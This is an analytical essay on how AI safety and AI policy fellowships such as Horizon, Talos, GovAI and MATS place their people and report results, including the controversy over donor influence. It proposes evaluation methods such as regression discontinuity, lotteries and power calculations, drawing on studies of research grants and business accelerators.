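| Talos | Early-career applicants, preferably EU citizens | Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels, then four to six months | Think tanks and other policy organisations, mostly in Brussels | Donors | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy and safety roles |
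| GovAI seasonal fellowship | 18,000 applications in 2025 | Three months | GovAI, in London or Washington | Donors | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role a year later |
| IAPS | Thousands of applications in one round; 28 fellows in 2026 | Three months | IAPS | Donors | Fellows' backgrounds, not their later jobs |
| Stanford course | Enrolled students; no prerequisites | One term | Stanford | The university and its students | None |

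#### Teaching policy to technical people

Online training is the easiest way to start because people can keep their jobs while they study. GovAI's remote Policy Program takes twelve weeks part-time, and 16 people completed it in 2025. Horizon's training also fits around a job. *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes lessons on how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, followed by a weekend in Washington with specialists who already work there.

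Horizon runs a nine-month remote Career Accelerator for people who don't have a fellowship. It provides a mentor with policy experience, advice on security clearances and introductions to hiring managers, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). One former participant says the programme cut their move into Washington policy from the years they had expected to months.

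If the employers MATS interviewed are right, the lessons can supply only part of what technical people lack. The mentors and introductions may matter more, because they give an outsider some of the contacts that a former congressional intern already has.

#### Teaching technology to policy people

An experienced official already has contacts, citizenship and perhaps a security clearance. These are slow or impossible for an outsider to acquire, while anyone can study machine learning at home. Imperial College London taught 20 British civil servants in 2025, and one of them said in Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* that the experience had deepened his appreciation of the need to connect technical innovation with policymaking. GovAI planned to offer a policy course to congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026.

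Busy officials have limited time to learn technical material. After a short course, an official can probably ask a developer better questions, but she is unlikely to notice that a test needs 50 attempts instead of one. Someone who has run such tests for a living would notice at once.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025) set out to teach both groups together at Stanford. The four instructors come from law, political science and computer science. Two have also worked directly on AI governance. Rob Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute, and Anka Reuel was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

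Most students write a philosophy paper, a group policy memo and a report for a "technical governance lab", each worth 30% of the grade. The lab is much like writing an enforceable test. Students choose a risk that matters for policy, such as deception, and criticise the existing tests for it. They then design a better test, including its data, its measures and how it would fit into regulation. They can earn extra credit by trying the test on a few models.

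The law students don't have to do the lab. The law school grades them differently, so they take part in the policy memo and write a long research paper instead. They can therefore finish the course without designing a test, and nobody has to run one. A joint project with a law student and a programmer in every group would be closer to the actual work, though two sets of grading rules would make it awkward to organise.

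#### Placing people inside government

Employers told MATS that working inside a real policy process was far more valuable than a separate policy project. They suggested placements in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Horizon comes closest to placing people with both technical depth and policy connections. After training, fellows spend April and May applying to hosts, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Hosts direct all of the fellows' work, and Horizon pays their salaries. Most of the early fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. A mid-level fellow costs $260,000 in salary alone over two years, more than thirteen times the stipend for the main MATS programme.

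Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that most receive several offers. This is good evidence that offices want technical help, but weaker evidence that they would pay for it, because hosts get a full-time specialist without paying the salary.

Talos follows the same order on a smaller budget. Its appeal on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, describes a programme for 40 to 50 people a year. Talos pays a stipend of €2,000 a month, which comes to €8,000 to €12,000 per placement. The hosts are mostly think tanks, so fellows learn more about how outsiders advise the EU institutions than about how those institutions work from within.

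GovAI's fellows spend their three months on a research project they choose, with a supervisor, seminars and introductions to practitioners. This is closer to the separate projects that employers rated less highly. But GovAI also takes visiting scholars for a year and has seconded some of its staff to the British technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries.

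### Counting policy jobs

Talos Network says that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety" between 2022 and 2025. It published the figure in an appeal for €200,000. The 58 could include people on short contracts as well as permanent officials.

Talos may also be counting placements that it pays for itself. Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) says that Talos funds the placements, which last four to six months. Fellows who started that October would still have had Talos funding at the end of the year. If they are among the 83, the percentage depends partly on how Talos classified them.

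GovAI's figure of about 60% is the lowest of the three and probably the most informative. GovAI checked alumni a year after their fellowship ended and counted only longer-term roles in AI governance. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, a category in which GovAI includes AI safety work outside governance. GovAI does not say how many alumni the percentage is based on, but it could easily publish the number now that it has built its first comprehensive database of their careers.

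The same report puts the number of GovAI fellows in 2025 at 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The second figure fits better with GovAI's plan to host around 100 fellows in 2026, which it describes as an increase of nearly 25%. If all 18,000 applications were for the fellowship, about one in 220 succeeded, so selection could explain much of the placement rate.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, states that 100% of fellows who completed the programme stayed in policy and public service. Horizon's own *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) also counts alumni who went on to graduate programmes. Neither source's count covers people who left early. The category is also very broad, since an AI specialist who moved to a job in housing policy would still count. Fellows have also just spent up to two years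 in a Washington office, which gives them good reason to look for their next job nearby and may partly explain the high rate.

#### What job titles leave out

Policy jobs are an even poorer measure of impact than research jobs. A researcher's name appears on her paper, but an aide can seldom reveal which sentence of a bill she wrote. Colleagues, lawyers and other offices will have rewritten it several times, and the bill may take years to pass or never pass. An aide who corrected the testing clause in an AI law and an aide who answered letters from voters each count as one placement.

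Job counts are also misleading when fellows already had connections. Nine of the ten senior fellows listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) had already worked in government, the armed forces, elected politics or an international body, as had at least four of the other 18 fellows. One of the seniors, Ben Carroll, works on national security policy at the UK's AI Security Institute. If he is still there next year, a count of alumni in important government posts would include him, even though he held the post before the fellowship began.

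Another senior fellow, Calvin Duff, had built neural networks at a NASA research centre before spending a decade in the British Foreign Office, and he had recently finished a fellowship at GovAI. He already had both technical and policy experience when IAPS chose him, and IAPS and GovAI can now both list him as a fellow.

IAPS may still have chosen well. A retired army officer who learns how AI fails may use that knowledge straight away, because former colleagues will take his calls. Teaching him might do more good than teaching a student without such contacts. But if he returns to the same job afterwards, counting new jobs would leave him out, while counting everyone in government would credit the programme with a career he already had.

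#### Better measures

Hiring by the host office is a more demanding test than placement, because the office gets the fellow's help for free during the fellowship but must pay from its own budget afterwards. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Programmes could report how often this happens. They should also report how often a host asks for another fellow, since an office that loses an election or faces a hiring freeze may be unable to keep someone it values.

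Programmes could check after two and five years whether alumni still work in government. Leaving isn't always a failure, because a former official may do useful work at a safety nonprofit. But if most alumni leave for AI companies within two years, donors and the public should know.

Supervisors can describe work that nobody outside the office can see. Their ratings will probably be generous because the fellow costs the office nothing, so an evaluator should ask about particular events, such as whether the fellow found a mistake in a draft that others had missed, and whom the office would have asked if she hadn't been there. Supervisors would answer more frankly to an outside evaluator who promised confidentiality than to the programme's own staff.

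A programme could also test the skill directly by asking applicants to correct a flawed testing requirement for AI models, then setting a similar task at the end of the programme. An engineer and a government lawyer would mark both without knowing which came first. If the programme also asked applicants whom they already knew in government, evaluators could separate contacts made through the programme from older ones.

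### Donors and lawmaking

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the criticism concerned Horizon, which had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for its first cohort. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, each with a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

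Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Stretton thought fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest or their backers could make money.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more worried about the agenda. She feared that a well-funded network concerned with human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. It might also promote licences for advanced AI that only the largest companies could get.

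Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows in Congress.

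Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that complicates the reply about selection. According to the document, the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the condition about catastrophic risks.

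The replies are strongest against the suggestion that donors tell fellows what to do. Hosts choose the fellows and supervise their work, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy gave anyone instructions. But a donor who wants lawmakers to worry about catastrophic risk doesn't need to instruct the fellows it funds if they already worry about it. A senator with one AI specialist will hear a lot about whatever that specialist thinks is important.

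Without the fellows, however, the same offices might depend more on company lobbyists, the danger Zwetsloot gave as a reason for having experts on staff. Stretton's remedy would prevent most AI fellows from working on AI bills and so remove the reason to hire them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would have few drawbacks and would let voters and other offices judge the advice for themselves.

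Fortune (2023) repeated the story within days. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the criticism, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. It reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the article shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to do so.

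Horizon again replied that hosts direct the fellows' work and that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of views. According to the Examiner, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is some evidence that hosts don't regard it as partisan. That doesn't answer Raji's objection, because members of both parties can adopt the same view of AI.

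Horizon's list of funders has grown since 2023, but its funding is not much more transparent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $17.4 million, more than half the total, came through three large donor-advised funds, which pass on money at the suggestion of donors whom the filings don't name. This anonymity makes Skaggs's demand for disclosure harder to meet.

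Talos raises a similar question in Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant for the fellowship. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, and some Talos alumni now work at the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. A fellow at a think tank has less direct power than a Senate aide, but the conflict is the same kind.

The dispute also discourages programmes from publishing better evidence. The Examiner took two of its examples from profiles on Horizon's website, one of a fellow who had supported export controls at a House committee and another of a fellow who had researched them at the Commerce Department. Donors would like evidence that their fellows changed a law, but that evidence would strengthen the case that donors are influencing legislation. Rehiring rates and supervisors' ratings partly avoid this problem because they show whether hosts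 found fellows useful without crediting the fellows with a policy.

### Hiring by governments

Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped government offices would one day have their own permanent experts, making fellowships like his unnecessary. The EU has made some progress towards this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The information comes from an answer that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave to a member of the European Parliament in 2026.

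Governments can therefore recruit technical people directly, at least for a specialised office. The figures don't show how many of the 40 had worked in policy before or how many came through Talos. They also don't show whether 40 people are enough to check the work of several companies that each employ thousands.

The evidence for Britain and the United States is less direct. GovAI names the AI Security Institute among the employers of its recent fellows and scholars, and Imperial's course suggests that other British departments want to train their existing staff. In the United States, Horizon advertised a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni in 2025 and more than 100 in 2026, so it is adding people in the tens. For 2027 it has created a senior level for people with about twelve or more years' experience, who would lead projects and advise senior officials. This fits the wider shortage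 of experienced people, but it is evidence of what Horizon expects offices to want, not yet of whom they will hire.

Large agencies can also manage with fewer people who have both skills. The AI Office can ask an engineer and a lawyer to draft a testing requirement together, as long as someone knows both subjects well enough to notice when they misunderstand each other. A senator's office may have one person to cover all of technology policy, so that person needs both skills. These offices have the least money to compete for such people, so donors' willingness to pay the salary matters most there.

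## Comparison groups and natural experiments

Nearly all published programme results describe people the programmes admitted. To learn what a programme added, an evaluator also needs a comparison group of non-participants whose careers show what participants might have done anyway. Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit looked for such groups in the published evidence of 17 programmes, including BlueDot Impact's courses, MATS and the Horizon fellowship. She used AI to find and extract each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page herself.

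| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Checking by hand would catch a figure the AI had invented, but not a report it had failed to find. The first zero is still probably accurate, because programmes had every reason to correct it if it was wrong. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length and cited only alumni surveys and testimonials. ML4Good's assessment has no comparison group either.

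Some of the audit's broader statements need correcting. Thomas-Walters writes that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants, but BlueDot offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants to its 2022 alignment course. She puts a MATS cohort at 60, about half the number of offers MATS made for summer 2026. The 17 also overlap, since she counts both SPAR and Kairos, which runs SPAR.

She also found that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd thought the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money. He also pointed out that MATS, the best-funded of the group, publishes a lot of data. If he is right about the camp, programmes produce this kind of evidence when they need it to persuade donors, and large funders could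 get more of it by making it a condition of their grants.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which estimates a programme's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff. Application scores predict performance so loosely that applicants within a point of the cutoff, on either side, are probably about equally able. If the admitted applicants are much more likely to be working in AI safety later, the programme is a plausible reason.

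The evaluator first registers the study by publishing a dated plan that defines success and sets out the analysis. Thomas-Walters suggests using full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision as the main measure, and publications as a second.

Next, the programme supplies old application scores and the cutoff for each round, once it has applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data. The evaluator looks up everyone near the cutoff on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs doesn't know which applicants got in. Since many profiles list the fellowship, an assistant would have to copy out each person's later jobs, omitting the fellowship.

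The evaluator then plots the share of people in the field against their scores. In this invented example, the cutoff is 70 and each band contains the same number of applicants:

| Application score | Admitted | Working in AI safety after eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 39% |
| 65–69 | No | 43% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 62% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 66% |

Admitted applicants are 23 percentage points ahead of rejected applicants on average, and the two score bands nearest the cutoff differ by 19 points. But results improve by 4 points with each higher band on both sides of the cutoff, so part of each gap reflects differences between applicants that existed before the programme. Extending the two trends to the cutoff gives 45% for applicants who just miss it and 60% for those who just clear it. This 15-point difference is the estimated effect of the programme.

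In symbols, the evaluator fits this equation:

Y = a + b(S − c) + J × D + g × D(S − c)

Y is 1 if the person works in the field and 0 if not, S is the score, and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for those below. The terms b and g let the trend's slope differ on each side of the cutoff, and J is the jump at the cutoff.

Two checks can reveal whether the comparison is fair. If reviewers nudged their favourites over the cutoff, there will be suspiciously many applicants just above it and few just below. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should also be similar, on average, in ways the programme cannot have changed, such as how many papers they had published before applying.

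Programmes often make exceptions to their cutoffs, as MATS did for applicants with outstanding coding scores. An evaluator can allow for these exceptions with a "fuzzy" discontinuity design, which divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in admissions. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission by 50 percentage points and the chance of a safety job by 7.5 points, the estimated effect of admission is 7.5 ÷ 0.50 = 15 points.

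Even a good study of this kind would estimate only part of what a programme adds. Suppose a fellow and a near-miss applicant are the finalists for a job, and the employer picks the fellow because of her fellowship. The study would record a success above the cutoff and a failure below it, although the field would employ one person either way. When jobs are scarce, the method can therefore show a large effect for a programme that adds nobody to the field. An evaluator would still have to ask employers about the runner-up.

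Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place understates the benefit of a fellowship when those applicants join a later one. Someone rejected by ERA may get into MATS three months later, or into ERA the next year. The comparison then measures the benefit of one fellowship over another, which could be small even if fellowships in general matter a lot.

### How many people a study needs

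The required number depends on the size of the effect and on how much risk of error the evaluator accepts. By convention, researchers design a study so that it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which they call 80% power, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For a plain comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

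The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a placement rate of 60% from one of 45%:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

An evaluator would need about 170 participants and 170 comparable non-participants. Detecting a smaller effect, such as the difference between 60% and 50%, would take about 380 people in each group.

The same formula, run in reverse, gives the chance that a single cohort would reveal a 15-point effect. The table assumes that each programme can find as many suitable near-miss applicants as it has participants:

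| Cohort | People in each group | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, one round | 14 | 12% |
| ARENA, eighth round | 27 | 20% |
| GovAI, all fellows in 2025 | 81 | 49% |
| MATS, summer 2026 offers | 120 | 65% |

A small study would be easy to misread. If ARENA found placement rates of 60% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +41 percentage points. That range includes a very large benefit, but a careless reader might conclude that the bootcamp doesn't work. A commenter on the audit who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism warned of this. Another replied that uncertain results can still inform decisions if people consider the whole range instead of asking only whether the result is statistically significant.

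A discontinuity design needs more people than a plain comparison because it estimates where each trend meets the cutoff, at the edge of each group's data. If scores are spread evenly and the evaluator fits a separate straight line on each side, it needs four times as many people, or about 680 per side. A fuzzy cutoff that changes the chance of admission by only 50 percentage points would roughly quadruple that number again.

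MATS had only 446 alumni at the start of 2026, and many of them scored well above any cutoff, so no single fellowship could run this study soon. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes that programmes pool their data. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish research fellowships this year, so pooling may yield even 680 applicants near the cutoff over two or three years. However, a pooled study would give only an average across programmes and couldn't show which of them works. It would also have to match records by person, because someone Pivotal narrowly rejected may be a fellow at MATS.

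If pooling is impossible, Thomas-Walters would accept comparing admitted applicants with near misses, without fitting trends. In the invented example, this comparison would give 19 points instead of 15. A programme could publish such a figure as a probable upper limit, which would still be more informative than a placement rate alone.

### Research grants

Universities and governments have used admission cutoffs to study other competitive programmes for years. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the Veni grant, which gives €250,000 to recent PhDs in the Netherlands. The funder ranks applicants by score and supports everyone above a strict cutoff. The paper compares the two applicants just above the cutoff in each competition with the two just below it.

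| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the following eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more from later grants than the applicants who narrowly missed out. But the original grant had no detectable effect on their publications, citations or h-index, a combined measure of the two.

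Part of the reason was that losers were less likely to apply. Bol and colleagues found that this was because some chose not to compete, not because they left academia or moved abroad. The figures in the table imply that 25% of the narrow losers who applied were successful, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. The difference in applications accounts for 30% to 50% of the gap in mid-career grants, depending on the order of the calculation. The rest could be because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because winners had more time to write a good proposal.

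The Dutch result is a good reason to keep publications as a second measure of success in AI safety, alongside jobs. A fellowship could give people a credential that helps them get their next position, and discourage those it rejects, without making anyone a better researcher. An evaluator who looked only at employment would then find a large effect. However, a fellowship that supplies a mentor might improve research in ways that money alone does not.

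*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, also found that grant winners went on to receive more research income than non-winners but did not differ from them overall in academic output. Among women, however, winners improved their citations and influence in their field more than non-winners did.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* pools data from several studies that followed both winners and rejected applicants for medical grants. Winners published an average of 17.6 articles in the four or five years after funding began, and rejected applicants published 12.9. That looks like an advantage of 4.7 articles, but the winners were already ahead by 15.0 to 11.3 in a similar period beforehand. Subtracting each group's earlier output leaves a much smaller effect:

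(17.6 − 15.0) − (12.9 − 11.3) = 1.0 article

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant, though they can start at different levels. Fellowships could use it for publications, since they know what applicants had published when they applied. It works less well for jobs, because almost nobody in either group has a safety job at the start, and people with better prospects would be more likely to get one later even if the fellowship did nothing.

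### A start-up accelerator

Business accelerators resemble fellowships more closely than grants do, because they admit cohorts for a fixed term and provide money, office space, advice and contacts. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives young companies about $40,000 and a shared office for six months. The data cover seven rounds, with 3,258 applicants and 616 participants.

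Three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application, and the programme usually admitted the top 100. It made many exceptions, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. In a simple comparison with everyone who did not take part, participants were 5.6% more likely to raise capital afterwards. Near the cutoff, the researchers found that the money and office space did not significantly affect any outcome. Either the advantage in the simple comparison came from selection, or companies near the cutoff benefited less than others.

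A second cutoff gave a different result. Two months into the programme, companies could compete for extra "schooling", which meant monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, plus introductions and publicity. Judges scored 276 pitches and 59 companies got in, nearly all with scores above an informal cutoff of 3.6. At this cutoff, schooling raised the chance of securing more finance by an estimated 21%. Average capital raised went from about $37,000 to $112,000, and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. Schooling had no detectable effect on whether companies survived.

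An early draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance* (2015), called the effective part of the programme "mentoring services" and suggested that mentors helped founders by giving them access to the mentors' networks and holding them to their plans. If the same is true of fellowships, a stipend and a desk in Berkeley may matter less than the mentor. Programmes short of money could then shorten the funded period before cutting supervision hours.

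That is a strong conclusion to draw from 59 companies. Two of the six main results were only marginally significant, and removing a single company made either of them insignificant. The schooling also came with a public endorsement, so investors may have responded to the endorsement as much as to what the founders learned. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee had unusually good records partly because Leatherbee sat on the accelerator's advisory board, which also gave him some interest in the result.

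The study's methods are easier to transfer. Standard business databases did not cover most of the applicants, so the researchers collected outcomes from LinkedIn, Facebook and a database of start-up investments. They also surveyed all applicants, but only 9% replied. The online records agreed only loosely with the survey answers, which suggests that an AI safety evaluator should check a sample of LinkedIn records with the people they describe. Programmes could also randomly assign several judges to each application, as the study did. A commenter on the audit who had managed technical hiring warned that panel members often use the same label for different qualities, and recommended comparing different reviewers' marks for the same applicant.

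### Conferences for effective altruists

The example closest to AI safety is a study of a 2023 Australian conference for supporters of effective altruism, the movement that provided much of AI safety's funding and early recruits. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees before the event and six months later, and put the same questions to people on the Australian mailing list who did not attend. Although the title calls it a case-control survey, the analysis was a difference-in-differences. Both men were on the conference's organising committee, so the disappointing result they published was about their own work.

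Attitudes and behaviour changed by about the same amount in both groups across 20 measures, including donations, event attendance and friendships within the movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh write that they could rule out effects larger than about 20% for most measures.

Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys. According to a later calculation, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a modest change, defined as a fifth of a step on its answer scales. With around 200 people in each group, that chance would have been 80%. The two groups also differed from the start, and 41% of the attendees who answered the first survey dropped out before the second.

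The team that supports these conferences replied that most of the conferences' value comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, which a survey of average behaviour would miss. Readers added that regular attendees may already be doing nearly everything the survey asked about. Someone who gives 10% of her income and runs the local group can't easily become more engaged, but a conversation may still lead her to a better job. AI safety programmes should therefore measure what they are trying to change. A reading group that hopes to redirect students should ask about careers, and it would learn most from first-time attendees.

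Fodor and Tidmarsh would have preferred to compare attendees with people who had been accepted but could not attend, but they found too few. Fellowships could collect such cases over several years. For example, eight people who received offers for ARENA's eighth round were unable to attend. People who missed the programme because of visa problems are a much better match for participants than rejected applicants are, but people who turned it down for a job are not.

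### The programmes' objections

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to speed people up, so it shouldn't be judged mainly on whether they would have been hired without it. MATS selects the strongest applicants, and he argued that they would not come if they had a better option. Their choice does show that MATS was their best option, but not how much better it was than the next one.

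Evaluators can also use a comparison group to measure acceleration, by recording the share of each group in a safety job after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. If fellows are far ahead after one year but near misses have caught up by the third year, the programme has helped people enter the field sooner. If the gap never closes, the programme has led some fellows into safety work they would not otherwise have done, or the near misses have given up.

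A commenter who works in global health suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery from among its best applicants. Kidd objected to this more strongly than to any other proposal. He said there may be only a few years left before AGI, so "every MATS cohort counts", and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they might leave if MATS chose for them. He also thought the results would arrive too late, because the most valuable outcomes, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

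As Thomas-Walters pointed out, these objections don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would change no admissions and take no mentor's time. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for results, because people who applied in 2024 have already had two years to find jobs. The same commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. For 340 people, that would cost $17,000, less than one MATS fellow's stipend.

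The mentors' role makes MATS harder to study, because no single score decides who gets in. The waiting list may be a better source of near misses than the score. Comparing the approximately 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list with the 120 who received offers would have about an even chance of detecting a 15-point effect, as long as few people on the waiting list got a place later.

#### Private evaluations by funders

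According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the investigations. He suspected these might be better than an independent study, because judging safety research takes expertise that few evaluators have. Even experts disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models on people's preferences, has made AI safer.

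That disagreement matters for judging the value of someone's research, but an evaluator can check whether that person has a safety job without settling it. Another commenter objected that funders have to choose the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, relies on specialists to measure whether a treatment works.

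Coefficient Giving's public statements reveal little about how its unpublished investigations handle the counterfactual. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, relies on general arguments, large surveys and many conversations with people who already work on AI risk. The unpublished investigations may be more rigorous, but other donors and applicants cannot check them.

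A study of past applicants is vulnerable to selective reporting, a problem the global health commenter also raised. A programme could analyse its records privately and hand them over only if it liked the result. Registering the analysis afterwards would not help, because the programme would already know the result. Several programmes could guard against this by promising publicly, before anyone has looked up the outcomes, that an outside evaluator will publish whatever she finds.

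#### The few who matter most

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good said that in a camp of 15 people, the best three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that the organisers run it mostly for those three. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would not show how much the camp helped them. Another commenter made a similar point, that a few people supply most of the impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its greatest difference for those near the cutoff.

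Both can be right about the people and still disagree about the total. Suppose each of the top three would contribute ten times as much as anyone else, and the camp raises their chance of entering the field from 85% to 95%. It raises the chance for the other 12 from 45% to 60%:

Top three: 3 × 10 × 0.10 = 3.0

Other twelve: 12 × 1 × 0.15 = 1.8

The stars account for most of the benefit even though the camp changes their prospects less. If the camp raised their chance by only 2 points, their share would fall to 0.6 and the others would matter more. Nobody has measured how much the camp raises their chance. Results from Start-Up Chile slightly support Thomas-Walters, because the estimated benefit of schooling was larger near the cutoff than in a simple comparison of all competitors. The researchers favoured the explanation that stronger companies could get similar help elsewhere.

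A discontinuity study estimates effects only for people near the cutoff, which British government training slides from the ETF Evaluation Academy list as the method's key limitation. It is therefore best suited to deciding whether a programme should grow. If people just above the cutoff gain a lot, MATS should probably admit more applicants like them. Deciding whether a programme should exist also requires evidence about its best participants, perhaps from detailed case studies like those of 80,000 Hours or from strong applicants who could not attend.

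#### A lottery among near-equal applicants

Randomising every place would give the clearest evidence of a programme's effect, including on the strongest applicants, but even some people who want better evidence thought it unfair to reject the best applicant by chance. To avoid most of that unfairness, MATS could admit its clearest 80 choices as usual, then draw lots among the next 80 for the remaining 40 places. If reviewers can't reliably tell those 80 apart, chance already decides much of the outcome, and a lottery would only make that explicit. Mentors could limit the draw to applicants they would be equally happy to supervise.

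A lottery would also remove the need to fit trends to scores, so 170 people per group would be enough. With 40 winners and 40 losers a round, MATS would need five rounds. At three cohorts a year and with an eighteen-month follow-up, the results would be available almost three years after the first draw. Kidd's objection about time is reasonable here. To get results much sooner, several programmes would have to run lotteries together.

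Losing the draw could still do some harm. Some people give up on AI safety after a rejection, and the Dutch scientists who narrowly missed a grant applied less often for the next one. That harm would also make the programme look better than it is, because the losers would do worse than if the fellowship had never existed. One commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate saying they had met the standard and been unlucky in the draw. It would cost almost nothing, and employers might take it nearly as seriously as the fellowship. If the losers with certificates did as well as the fellows, much of the fellowship's value would come from its selection.
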